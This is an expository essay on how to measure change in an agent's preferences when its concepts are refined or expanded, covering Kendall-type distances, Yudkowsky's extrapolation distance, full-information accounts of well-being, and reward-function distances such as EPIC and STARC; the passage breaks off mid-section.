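# Measuring how far an agent's preferences have moved when its concepts change

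## What preference distance is and why a change of concepts undoes it

Preference distance is a number that measures how far apart two sets of preferences are. It can be used to check an extrapolation, an attempt to work out what a person or an artificial agent would want after learning more, thinking longer or coming closer to what it wishes to be. Moral philosophers have an idea similar to extrapolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences quotes Richard Arneson's account of "ideally considered" preferences, the ones a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. The article adds that there seems to be no easy way to get from someone's actual preferences to these.

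*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what goal to give a very powerful AI, starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. If someone hands him box A, he gets what he asked for but not the diamond. In a sense, then, Fred wants box B. We can work this out by imagining a Fred who knows one more fact, where the diamond is, and asking what he would choose. The imagined Fred is so close to the real one that people skip this step and simply say that Fred wants box B.

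Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. His answer would probably depend on how his life went, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. Somewhere between the example of the box and the example of the code, it becomes doubtful that the result is still what Fred wants.

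A distance measure would help to set this limit. One could compute how far the extrapolated preferences are from Fred's present ones, set a threshold at the largest distance where they still count as his own, and refuse to act on anything beyond it. The threshold could not be zero, or Fred would be stuck with every mistake he now makes about what is worth wanting. Yudkowsky's notion of distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the result of the extrapolation to the present Fred. A more direct approach is to compare the two sets of preferences, which is easy as long as both are about the same things.

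### Distances on a fixed set

A utility function U gives each outcome in a fixed set a number, higher for better. These numbers rank the outcomes and also determine choices between gambles, because an agent that maximises expected utility values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If V = aU + b, with a greater than zero, then U and V rank all outcomes and gambles the same way and so express the same preferences. For example, the functions (0, 1, 4) and (3, 5, 11) on three outcomes express the same preferences, with a = 2 and b = 3.

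A distance between preferences should be zero for that pair, even though the two functions are different. Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudometric. It is never negative, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality (the distance from U to W is never more than the distance from U to V plus the distance from V to W), but it can be zero between different objects. A simple one rescales each function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, then takes the largest absolute difference between the two functions on any outcome. Both functions above become (0, 0.25, 1), so the distance between them is 0.

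When only the order of preferences is known, Kendall's distance is the share of pairs that the two orders rank in opposite ways. *FEN-Hedonic Games with Distance-Based Preferences* (2022), a paper on how players form coalitions, describes it as a well-known metric for strict orders (orders without ties). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone ranks three brands of mustard A over B over C, then tires of A and comes to like C better than A. This leaves open where B now ranks. If the new order is C over A over B, two of the three pairs have reversed (A with C, and B with C) and the distance is 2/3. If it is C over B over A, all three have reversed and the distance is 1. A threshold of 0.8 would allow the first change but block the second.

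Other distances measure change differently. *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) studied three ways to compare two users' preferences over the same finite set of outcomes. One was Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved. For the mustards, the sum is four in either new order, which is the maximum for three items. Under the footrule, only moving C to the top is therefore as large a change as reversing the whole list.

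Kendall's distance ignores how strong preferences are. Suppose two people both rank A over B over C and give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, but one gives B 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Kendall's distance between them is 0. Yet given a choice between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, the first person would take B and the second would take the coin flip. The largest gap between their utilities is 0.8, so a distance based on that gap does reflect the difference.

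The distance also depends on what is being ranked. When Fred learns where the diamond is, his ranking of the two boxes reverses, so Kendall's distance is 1. His ranking of the outcomes "diamond" and "no diamond" doesn't change, so the distance there is 0. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, call a preference extrinsic if it depends on beliefs, as Fred's preference for a box does, and intrinsic if it rests on no other consideration. A threshold on change of values should apply to intrinsic preferences, because otherwise Fred would exceed it just by learning where the diamond is.

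### When the set itself changes

All these distances need a fixed set, and learning can replace that set. An agent's ontology is the set of states, outcomes or concepts in which it describes the world. Learning can refine an ontology by splitting old items into finer ones, or expand it by adding items that are not parts of any old one. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, illustrates both with the politics of a friend, Jan. Someone who sorts people into left and right refines their ontology when they learn to tell libertarians from authoritarians, because "left" then divides into left-libertarian and left-authoritarian. Someone who sorts people into liberals, centrists and conservatives expands theirs when they acquire the concept of a leftist, which adds a fourth category. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), which takes the distinction from the economists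 Karni and Vierø, formally defines refinement as dividing the same space more finely and expansion as enlarging the space.

An ontology can also lose items. LessWrong, a discussion site, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals, which were based on that faith, may no longer make sense. Similarly, de Blanc (2011) observes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an artificial agent with a goal about atoms may adopt a new theory of physics that doesn't mention them.

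Let U be the old utility function, defined on the old ontology O₀, and V the new one, defined on the new ontology O₁. Suppose a voter's U assigns 1 to a government of the left and 0 to a government of the right. After the refinement, V assigns 1 to a left-libertarian government, 0.7 to a right-libertarian one, 0.2 to a left-authoritarian one and 0 to a right-authoritarian one. Computing U − V requires a value from both functions for each item, but V has no value for "left" and U has none for "left-libertarian". Kendall's distance is also undefined. The old order contains one pair and the new order six, and no pair occurs in both, so the share of reversed pairs is 0/0.

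The old and new preferences here have no common domain, a set of items that both rank, because every item has been refined. Expansion may leave all the old items intact, and a loss may leave some of them, so one can still compute a distance over the items that remain. That distance doesn't measure any change involving other items. If the voter who learns of leftists keeps the old order of liberals, centrists and conservatives, the distance over those three is 0, whether leftists now come first or last.

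### How work on preference change avoids the problem

This difficulty does not arise in most formal work on preference change, because the alternatives are fixed in advance. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that in several logical models, by Liu, van Benthem and others, and Andréka and others, preferences can be reordered but the set of outcomes stays the same. The modeller therefore has to know all the possibilities from the start, even those the agent is unaware of. Cadilhac and colleagues name Hansson's 1995 model as an exception because it allows new preferences over options previously unknown to the agent, though it leaves out how preferences interact with beliefs.

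*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) also assumes one finite set of items. (AGM is a standard theory of how to revise beliefs.) Its opening example has the same structure as the mustard example: an agent ranks 1 over 2 over 3 and must accept that 3 is better than 1. By Kendall's distance, the orders 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1 are equally far from the old one, since each reverses two of the three pairs. Haret and Wallner choose between them by importance instead of distance. The agent ranks its old comparisons by importance and keeps the more important one, so an agent that cares more about 1 over 2 than about 2 over 3 ends with 3, 1, 2.

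niplav's forum post *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* represents preferences as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from the better option to the worse. The distance to a consistent ranking is the number of arrows that must be added or deleted to reach it, and the repair is to find the ranking with the smallest distance. If an agent prefers a to b and has no view on c, three rankings tie, each two arrows away. The post rules out adding or removing points: "we stay firmly inside the agent's ontology/world model". Later it suggests in passing that one could run the same repair on the new graph after a point splits or several merge. That would make the new preferences consistent, but it would not measure how far they had moved from the old ones.

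One could lift the restriction by using an edit distance between graphs that also counts added and deleted points. But then an agent that had only learned to tell two soups apart would score as having changed its values, and someone would still have to decide which old point corresponds to which new one.

### Translation, distance and dependence

That decision is a translation, and it is easy to confuse with the measurement that follows it. A case from Cadilhac and colleagues shows the difference. A woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. One day she eats a delicious soup and learns that it contains turmeric. She finds that turmeric suits soup but not fish, and from then on she prefers soup with turmeric to fish with or without it. She still prefers fish to soup when neither contains turmeric.

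We can write her old preference as U(fish) = 1 and U(soup) = 0. The new ontology has four dishes, and the table lists invented values for her new function V alongside two translations of U. Translation by dish uses the dish's name, so all fish gets 1 and all soup gets 0. Translation by flavour is based on the assumption that she preferred fish because it tasted better, so each dish is scored by taste.

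| Dish | New values V | U translated by dish | U translated by flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup with turmeric | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain fish | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fish with turmeric | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Plain soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three questions now come apart:

- How should one translate the old values into the new ontology?
- How far do the new values lie from the translation?
- How much does that distance depend on which translation one chose?

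Once a translation is in place, measuring the distance is routine. Compared with the translation by dish, V reverses two of the six pairs (each kind of fish against soup with turmeric), so Kendall's distance is 1/3. Two more pairs are tied in the translation, and counting each tie as half a reversal raises the distance to 1/2. Compared with the translation by flavour, V reverses no pairs, so the distance is 0. The largest gap in utility is 1 with the translation by dish and 0.2 with the translation by flavour. If the threshold on Kendall's distance is 0.2, her new tastes count as foreign to her under the translation by dish but as her own under the translation by flavour.

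Both translations match U on the only two dishes she knew, plain fish and plain soup, so U can't be used to choose between them. One could also treat the episode as an expansion and compare only those two dishes, but this gives a distance of 0 and leaves out her new favourite. Cadilhac and colleagues count the case as a change of intrinsic preference, but grant that it is arguably a revision caused by a change of belief. The translation by flavour fits that second description better.

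Someone who picks the translation after seeing V could pick V itself, as long as V ranks fish above soup where turmeric is absent, and report a distance of zero. Enforcing a threshold therefore requires a rule that fixes the translation independently of V.

It is not clear what changing as little as possible, an obvious candidate for the rule, means once the concepts have changed. Pettigrew gives an example about beliefs. Someone with no information about Jan assigns a probability of 1/3 each to Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative, then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. To keep liberal and conservative equally likely, they must divide the old 1/3 between the two new categories. To keep an even spread over all the categories, they must give each of the four 1/4, which makes liberal twice as likely as conservative. Pettigrew considers the even spread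 quite reasonable. Steele, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, goes further, arguing that the boundary between old and new commitments blurs when awareness grows, so there is "no general notion of conservative change". The argument concerns beliefs, but the woman with the soup faces the same difficulty with her preferences. She can keep her ranking of dishes or her ranking of flavours, which she had no reason to tell apart before she knew of turmeric.

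## Yudkowsky's distance as difficulty of explanation

Yudkowsky defines distance as how difficult it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition, his term for what the person would want after extrapolation, to their present self, together with how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. This measure avoids the problem of translation because it doesn't compare two preference orders. He also describes a volition by its spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out today. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Yudkowsky warned that all three quantities were "ad hoc" and expected to replace them once he had worked out more of the theory.

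Distance has four grades:

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | What the person actually decides | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | The person would readily agree if someone explained it | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | It would become obvious in hindsight, after long education and argument | Fred does not want Steve dead |
| Long | The present self finds it incomprehensible | Distant future selves put a huge value on cheesecake |

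In the third example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that his real reason is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky's definition of distance includes both how hard a conclusion is to explain and how firm the reasoning behind it is, but these can vary independently. A long mathematical proof may consist entirely of firm steps and still be very hard to explain to a beginner. A guess that Fred would enjoy a fruit he has never tried is easy to explain but uncertain. Yudkowsky gives no rule for combining the two, and his grades of distance depend only on how hard the explanation is.

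### Fred and the code

Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but one could measure the distance as the number of hours in the shortest lesson after which the present self would agree with the extrapolated wish. For box B, the lesson takes a minute, because someone only has to open the box. For Fred's wish about the code of a benevolent AI, it takes years, say 10,000 hours.

This calculation needs no common domain. Even if the old and new Fred share no concepts that bear on the code, the distance is defined as the length of the lesson, which includes teaching the missing concepts. A change of concepts therefore adds to the distance, because Fred has to learn each new concept before he can agree to anything stated in it. The definition of the long grade reflects this by describing a long-distance volition as "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible".

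The distance is specific to each wish, though, rather than to the new ontology as a whole. Yudkowsky points out that Fred wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Explaining the code to Fred would take 10,000 hours, but an hour might be enough to explain why he would want to veto code for such an AI. The explanation could mostly use words he already has, since everyone he knows would die.

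The measure also counts things other than changes in value. If Fred had grown up among programmers, the same wish about the code might be a few hours away. Yudkowsky concedes something similar about Steve. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would treat Fred's later regret like his regret over the wrong box and call the distance short. Fred changes in the same way in that world as in ours, but people there are used to such changes.

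Reversals of value cause the opposite problem. Suppose the extrapolated Fred enjoys tormenting his children. The present Fred understands this at once, but no argument will ever persuade him to agree. The distance isn't short, because he doesn't agree, or medium, because education doesn't help, or long, because he understands. If the lesson has to last until Fred agrees, the distance is infinite, but if it only has to last until he understands, the distance is a few seconds. The grades don't settle which of these counts, because the short grade is about agreement and the long one is about comprehension.

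Yudkowsky doesn't insist on agreement because he thinks any good future is bound to contain something that would horrify people now. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that slavery was gone, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. If changes had needed the agreement of people at the time, some that he considers progress would have been blocked. A threshold based on comprehension would have allowed them, but it would also allow the Fred who torments his children.

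### How distance weakens a wish

Yudkowsky recommends something like a threshold for people who help other people. A friend should not extrapolate Fred beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because human guesses are unreliable and humans are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the friend should accept his answer.

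Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should instead give an extrapolated wish gradually less influence as its distance, spread and muddle increase, and that this influence should fall faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for no reason we can now understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

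He gives no formula, but suppose a positive wish loses half its weight with each unit of distance and a negative wish loses a tenth. At five units, the positive wish keeps about 3% of its weight and the negative one about 59%. Multiplying by the 80% probability gives 0.025 and 0.47. If the AI acts on anything that scores at least 0.3, it protects cheesecakes but doesn't promote them. At that probability, it follows positive wishes up to a distance of about 1.4 and negative ones up to about 9.3.

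The distinction between positive and negative wishes can depend on concepts. Yudkowsky explains it by saying that ruling out a narrow slice of the possible futures takes less agreement than steering humanity into one. But how narrow a slice is depends on how one divides the futures. If the only possibilities are a government of the left and one of the right, "left" covers half of them. If "left" is then divided into three kinds, it covers three of the four possibilities. Keeping its share fixed would require a way of weighing futures that doesn't change when concepts do.

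In the same essay, Yudkowsky moved these rules from the initial design to a list of features that people might later choose, because he came to think the rules would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. Elsewhere in the essay, he would let medium-distance volitions override muddled short-distance opposition. He could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible long-distance volition, but only if there were a comprehensible reason to do so.

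### Before or after the lesson

An explanation changes the person who receives it. Before the lesson, Fred can't judge a wish about code because he doesn't understand it. Afterwards he can, but 10,000 hours of teaching have changed him, and his agreement may be a product of the teaching. A long enough lesson turns him into the extrapolated Fred, so his agreement is guaranteed. The grades of distance don't specify whether the Fred of today or the educated Fred should judge. The distance to the finished code is long if judged by today's Fred, who can't understand it, but medium if judged by the educated Fred, who would find it obvious. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a philosophy paper, describes a related difficulty for theories of well-being, which need a stable standard even when the preferences that set it are unstable.

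Counting hours also favours whatever produces agreement fastest. A short course of heroin might win someone over to a life of heroin more quickly than any argument could. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by lukeprog and crazy88 (2012), a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, grants that an addicted Eliezer would think heroin a great idea, but denies that this is a reason to give him any. The commenter argues that Eliezer should judge the future experiences and desires by his present values, with accurate knowledge of them but without being swayed by them.

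That makes the earlier self the judge, which works for heroin because most people already have a view on addiction. Fred has no view on code, so before he can judge it by his present values, someone has to translate the code into his terms or his values into the terms of programming. Measuring the length of a lesson avoids this translation only by letting the pupil's values change during the lesson.

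### Objections to a fully informed self

Philosophers have debated the far end of extrapolation in the form of full-information accounts, which say that what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully understood her possible lives. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these accounts to the intuitions that a person's good should be linked to what motivates her and that her motives improve when she is fully informed. The first intuition is a reason to stay close to the present self, and the second is a reason to move away from it.

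Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". One of his objections, as lukeprog and crazy88 summarise them, is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there will be many idealised versions of that person, and they may disagree. Yudkowsky's spread records this disagreement but does not resolve it, so a measure of distance still has many endpoints. If one idealised Fred is 100 hours away and another is 10,000, we need a reason to choose between them, and always choosing the nearest would favour whichever version had learned least.

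Sobel also claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to live another without bias. He therefore considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. By then the adviser may have a very different outlook from the selves who lived those lives, and may be unable to judge them properly. The process might even drive the adviser insane. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern reconstructs the argument and finds that it assumes the judge must never err. Without that assumption, the adviser's imperfect judgement matters much less. gwern also cites a reply by Anton Tupa, who thinks a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up its point of view.

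If Sobel is right about experience, the only way to explain some wishes to a person is to have them live the life involved. No description would have told the woman who discovered turmeric how it tasted, but a bowl of soup was enough. Someone deciding whether to have children or enter a monastery might need decades of experience to understand the choice, and those decades would make them a different person from the one who asked.

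*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) examines the idea that we could judge our options well from a "birds-eye point of view", informed about all our possible lives at once. Rosati objects, among other things, that a person may not care what such a fully informed adviser wants. Norlin's (1995) review of the article gives the example of someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. The adviser needs empathy to grasp the hurt, but if the person herself has none, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would move someone who hates chocolate. The result of an extrapolation can therefore be foreign to her even if all the extra knowledge is correct and every step is firm.

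Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness decides which sensibilities a person will have, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves their tastes unchanged. She argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that no personality would be left to prefer either. Norlin replies that she shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. If Rosati is right, though, there is no fully informed self to serve as the endpoint, and distance can be measured only to selves who still have a standpoint of their own.

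A common reply is that the ideal self only advises the actual one. lukeprog and crazy88 quote Peter Railton's version, in which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full information. In their example, someone wants to go to the cinema. The fully informed self already knows the film times and doesn't want to look them up, but would advise the actual self to do so.

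Advice seems to restore a common domain, because both selves now rank the actual person's options, but rankings of actions can reverse without any change in values, as with Fred's boxes. Measuring a change in values still requires comparing the reasons behind the advice, and Fred may lack the concepts for those. Sobel also objects that an adviser used to near-perfection might find the actual life so limited that the person would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives after severe brain damage. The reply doesn't address this objection, and the adviser's advice in this case would be very easy to understand.

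*On the limits of idealized values* argues that hypothetical selves have no authority over what a person should value unless that person chooses to grant it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her present motives. On that view, a cold person who wishes she were kinder already has a reason to listen to an adviser with empathy. Yudkowsky also extrapolates people's wish to be better, though he notes that this may add considerable distance.

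### Chains of small steps

Yudkowsky's extrapolation can run in rounds. A person first asks which definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, since asking which they would choose if they were wiser would be circular. They then put the same question to that wiser self, and so on, "keeping track of the increasing distance". He doesn't explain how to keep track. If each self only has to accept the next one, ten easy steps may lead to a self whom the first would find incomprehensible.

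The triangle inequality gives some control. Call the selves P₀ to P₁₀ and let d be a distance between any two of them. Then:

d(P₀, P₁₀) ≤ d(P₀, P₁) + d(P₁, P₂) + … + d(P₉, P₁₀)

Suppose each self ranks the same five items, and each step swaps two neighbours in the ranking. Five items make ten pairs and each swap reverses one of them, so each step has a Kendall's distance of 0.1. Ten suitable swaps reverse the whole ranking, so the distance from the first ranking to the last is 1, the sum of the steps. A threshold of 0.3 on each step allows all ten swaps, but the same threshold on the running sum allows only three.

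The sum is only an upper bound on the distance between the first and last orders. If the ten steps swap the same two items back and forth, the sum is again 1, but the first and last orders are identical. Limiting the sum therefore limits the distance, but it can also block changes that cancel out. Measuring each self directly against P₀ avoids this problem, but it requires a distance between P₀ and selves whose concepts P₀ may not have.

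If the distance between two selves is the number of hours in the shortest lesson that turns one into the other, it satisfies the triangle inequality. Lessons can be given one after another, so the shortest lesson from the first self to the last takes no longer than all of them together. But this distance isn't a pseudometric, because it depends on direction. A programmer would need far less time to learn what Fred wants than Fred would need to learn programming. Yudkowsky's grades of distance can't be added, because nothing determines how many short distances make a long one.

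The bound also fails if the distance measure changes from step to step. Suppose Fred has two values and ranks honour above safety. He then learns eight more and keeps honour just above safety. The distance for this step is 0, measured over his original two values. Next he swaps honour and safety and changes nothing else. His ten values form 45 pairs, so the distance for this step is 1/45, or about 0.02. But the first and last Fred share only one pair, and its order has reversed, so the distance between them is 1. The steps sum to only about 0.02 because they are measured over different sets of pairs.

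Counting reversed pairs instead of taking their share fixes that example, but it doesn't help when concepts disappear and return. Suppose someone ranks A over B over C. They lose A and acquire D, and rank B over C over D. Then they lose B and regain A, and rank C over D over A. Neither step reverses any pair ranked both before and after it, yet the person started by ranking A over C and ended by ranking C over A. A running total of the steps bounds the overall change only if a single distance that obeys the triangle inequality covers every ontology in the chain.

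### Other limits on extrapolation

Yudkowsky's essay gives a rule for how far to extrapolate. An AI could go far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without conflicting with long-distance vetoes. If that failed, it could try a different order of evaluation, and if that failed too, it should conclude that humankind doesn't want anything in this sense. The rule adjusts distance to get agreement between people, but doesn't limit how far any one person may move. lukeprog and crazy88 discuss a different scheme, based on a proposal by Nick Bostrom, in which many extrapolated versions of a person vote and trade with each other. They warn that selecting versions at random might produce a parliament of the mad, but they don't limit how far a version can be from the original person and still get a vote.

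Later summaries of Yudkowsky's proposal put less weight on distance. The opening definition in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an endpoint where people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and know themselves perfectly. LessWrong's entry on the proposal, last edited in April 2026, leaves out spread, muddle and distance.

Philosophers have suggested limits on information instead. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account on which a person knows everything she is capable of knowing, and Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's view that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", and suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape the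 objections. Such limits restrict what goes into an extrapolation, but not necessarily how far the preferences move. One piece of available information may be enough for a believer to lose faith in God and most of their goals, while someone who memorises a railway timetable learns thousands of facts and wants the same things as before.

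## Reward distances on one state space, before and after a state is split

The most developed measures of distance between preferences over a fixed set of states come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers designed these measures to check whether a machine had correctly learned what people want, but they can also be used to compare an agent's old values with its new ones.

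A reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Later rewards count for less in this total, by a discount factor γ per step, so if γ is 0.5, a reward is worth half as much as the same reward one step earlier.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that comparing two reward functions by the behavior of agents trained on them can miss a difference. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A under either ranking. The error shows only if A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. A change in an agent's own values could stay hidden in the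 same way.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance between the reward functions themselves, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first step removes potential shaping, a way of rewriting a reward function that never changes which policies are best. Shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, let γ be 0.5 and let Φ be 2 for state C and 0 for all others. The agent then gains an extra 1 for entering C and loses 2 on leaving. If it leaves one step later, discounting makes the loss worth 1 at the time of entry, which cancels the gain. An agent that starts in C has the loss without the earlier gain, but no policy can avoid that.

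To undo shaping, EPIC replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, X, S′) − R(s, X, S′) − γR(S, X, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and an action X, all drawn at random from fixed distributions. Suppose R1 pays 0 for entering A, 1 for entering B and 2 for entering C, and each state is equally likely to be drawn. Without shaping, the formula just subtracts the average, which gives −1, 0 and 1. With the shaping above, moving from C to B pays 1 − 2 = −1. The average reward for a move is 4/3 from A or B, −2/3 from C, and 2/3 overall. The formula gives −1 + 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 0, the same number that entering B had without shaping.

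The second step is to compute the Pearson distance between the two corrected functions, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. The distance is 0 if the functions are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly anticorrelated. Multiplying either function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the distance.

Suppose R2 swaps the values of B and C, so that it assigns 0 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. Subtracting each reward's average gives (−1, 0, 1) for R1 and (−1, 1, 0) for R2. The products of their values in each state sum to 1, and the squares of each reward's values sum to 2, so ρ is 1/2 and the distance is √0.25 = 0.50.

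EPIC is a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between two reward functions bounds regret, the reward an agent loses under one function if it follows the best policy for the other. The bound is proportional to the distance, to the overall size of the reward function and to a constant K, which is large if the policies often take transitions that had little weight in calculating the distance.

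Those weights can change the distance a great deal. In one experiment, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. A reward function learned from labelled examples was at a distance of 0.036 from the true one, and an agent trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues also built a function called Mirage, identical to the true one except near a far-off spot, where the reward was higher than at the goal. With weights from an agent that moved at random, and so rarely reached the spot, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true function, yet an agent trained on it did very badly. The distance rose to 0.397 when the weights came from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot more often.

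### STARC and bounds on regret

To remove shaping, EPIC has to evaluate rewards for moves between all pairs of states, even when the move is impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function's value for this move is likely to be arbitrary, because nothing like it appeared in the training data. The paper's distance, DARD, uses a model of which moves are possible and evaluates rewards mostly on those.

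Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, turned the approach into a general recipe with three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only in ways that don't affect how it ranks policies.
2. Normalise: divide by a measure of size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure: take a distance between the results.

The first step removes more than shaping. If an action leads to B or C with equal probability, a reward of 1 in either case has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for B and nothing for C, so STARC treats the two as equivalent. A STARC distance therefore depends on the dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads to each state. But one can calculate some STARC distances from sampled moves, without knowing these probabilities in advance.

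Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by two conditions. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under R1. A distance is sound if there is a constant u such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ u · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R1, R2)

for all reward functions and all pairs of policies where R2 ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. The left side is the loss, measured by R1, from switching to a policy that R2 considers no worse. The term in brackets is the most that was at stake. A sound distance therefore can't be small if the worst such loss is large. A distance is complete if there is also a constant l such that, for any two reward functions, some switch of this kind loses at least l times the same product. A complete distance can't be large if the worst loss is small.

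For R1 and R2, suppose the agent makes one choice among A, B, C and gambles over them. Under R2, getting C for certain and flipping a coin between A and B are both worth 1. Under R1, C is worth 2 and the coin flip is worth 0.5. Switching from C to the coin flip therefore loses 1.5 under R1, which is 75% of R1's range of 2. No other switch to an option that is at least as good under R2 loses more.

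All STARC distances are sound and complete. Any other pseudometric with both properties is within fixed multiples of them, so Skalse and colleagues call their result essentially a complete answer to how to measure distance between reward functions. They show that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Its limit on regret depends on the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the choice of policy barely affects the total reward, for example because the function assigns rewards in the millions to impossible moves.

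They also tested how well 223 measures predicted regret on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance whose other steps are closest to EPIC's. The choice of normalisation and final distance also mattered. With one combination of the two, a measure that removes shaping as EPIC does had a correlation of 0.052.

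The proofs for STARC assume finite sets of states and actions and a single set of dynamics, whereas Gleave and colleagues extend EPIC's limit on regret to continuous spaces. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that their definition of soundness is relative to one transition function and one discount factor. They also choose a standard version of STARC that ranges from 0 to 1. For a single choice among A, B and C, the equivalent calculation subtracts each function's average, divides the result by its length and halves the distance between the two normalized functions. This equals the Pearson distance, so R1 and R2 are again 0.50 apart.

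### Later work

Later work has dealt with missing data and reducing computation, still with one set of states. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider a grid of 100 squares. There are at least 10,000 possible moves between squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will see fewer than 400. They test how missing moves affect EPIC, using eight states and reward functions that differ only by shaping, which EPIC should reduce to the same numbers. With every move sampled, the corrected reward for one move was the same in all 1,000 simulations. With about a third of the moves missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. Their own distance, SRRD, adds terms based on the moves seen and varied less. They object that STARC depends on estimates of long-run value, which can take nearly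 as much computation as training an agent.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes such distances as particularly suitable when a dataset already contains the true rewards, because no one then has to train a policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it over several rounds. It cites an analysis of EPIC distances as evidence that later rounds mostly adjust coefficients and rarely change the function's structure. That analysis is close to measuring how far an agent's preferences have moved, except that the states stay the same throughout.

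*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares weaker and stronger measures. The weakest, best-response distance, is the reward lost by taking the action that is best under an estimate rather than the one that is best under the true reward. The loss between R1 and R2 is 1, because B is best under R2 but is worth only 1 under R1, where C is worth 2. If a new function had swapped the values of A and B, the loss would be 0, because C would still be best under both functions.

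### Splitting a state

Now suppose the agent learns to tell apart eight kinds of B but cares about none of the differences. R1 gives 1 to all eight kinds and R2 gives 2 to all eight. These are the values they gave B before the split, so the distance between them should still be 0.50.

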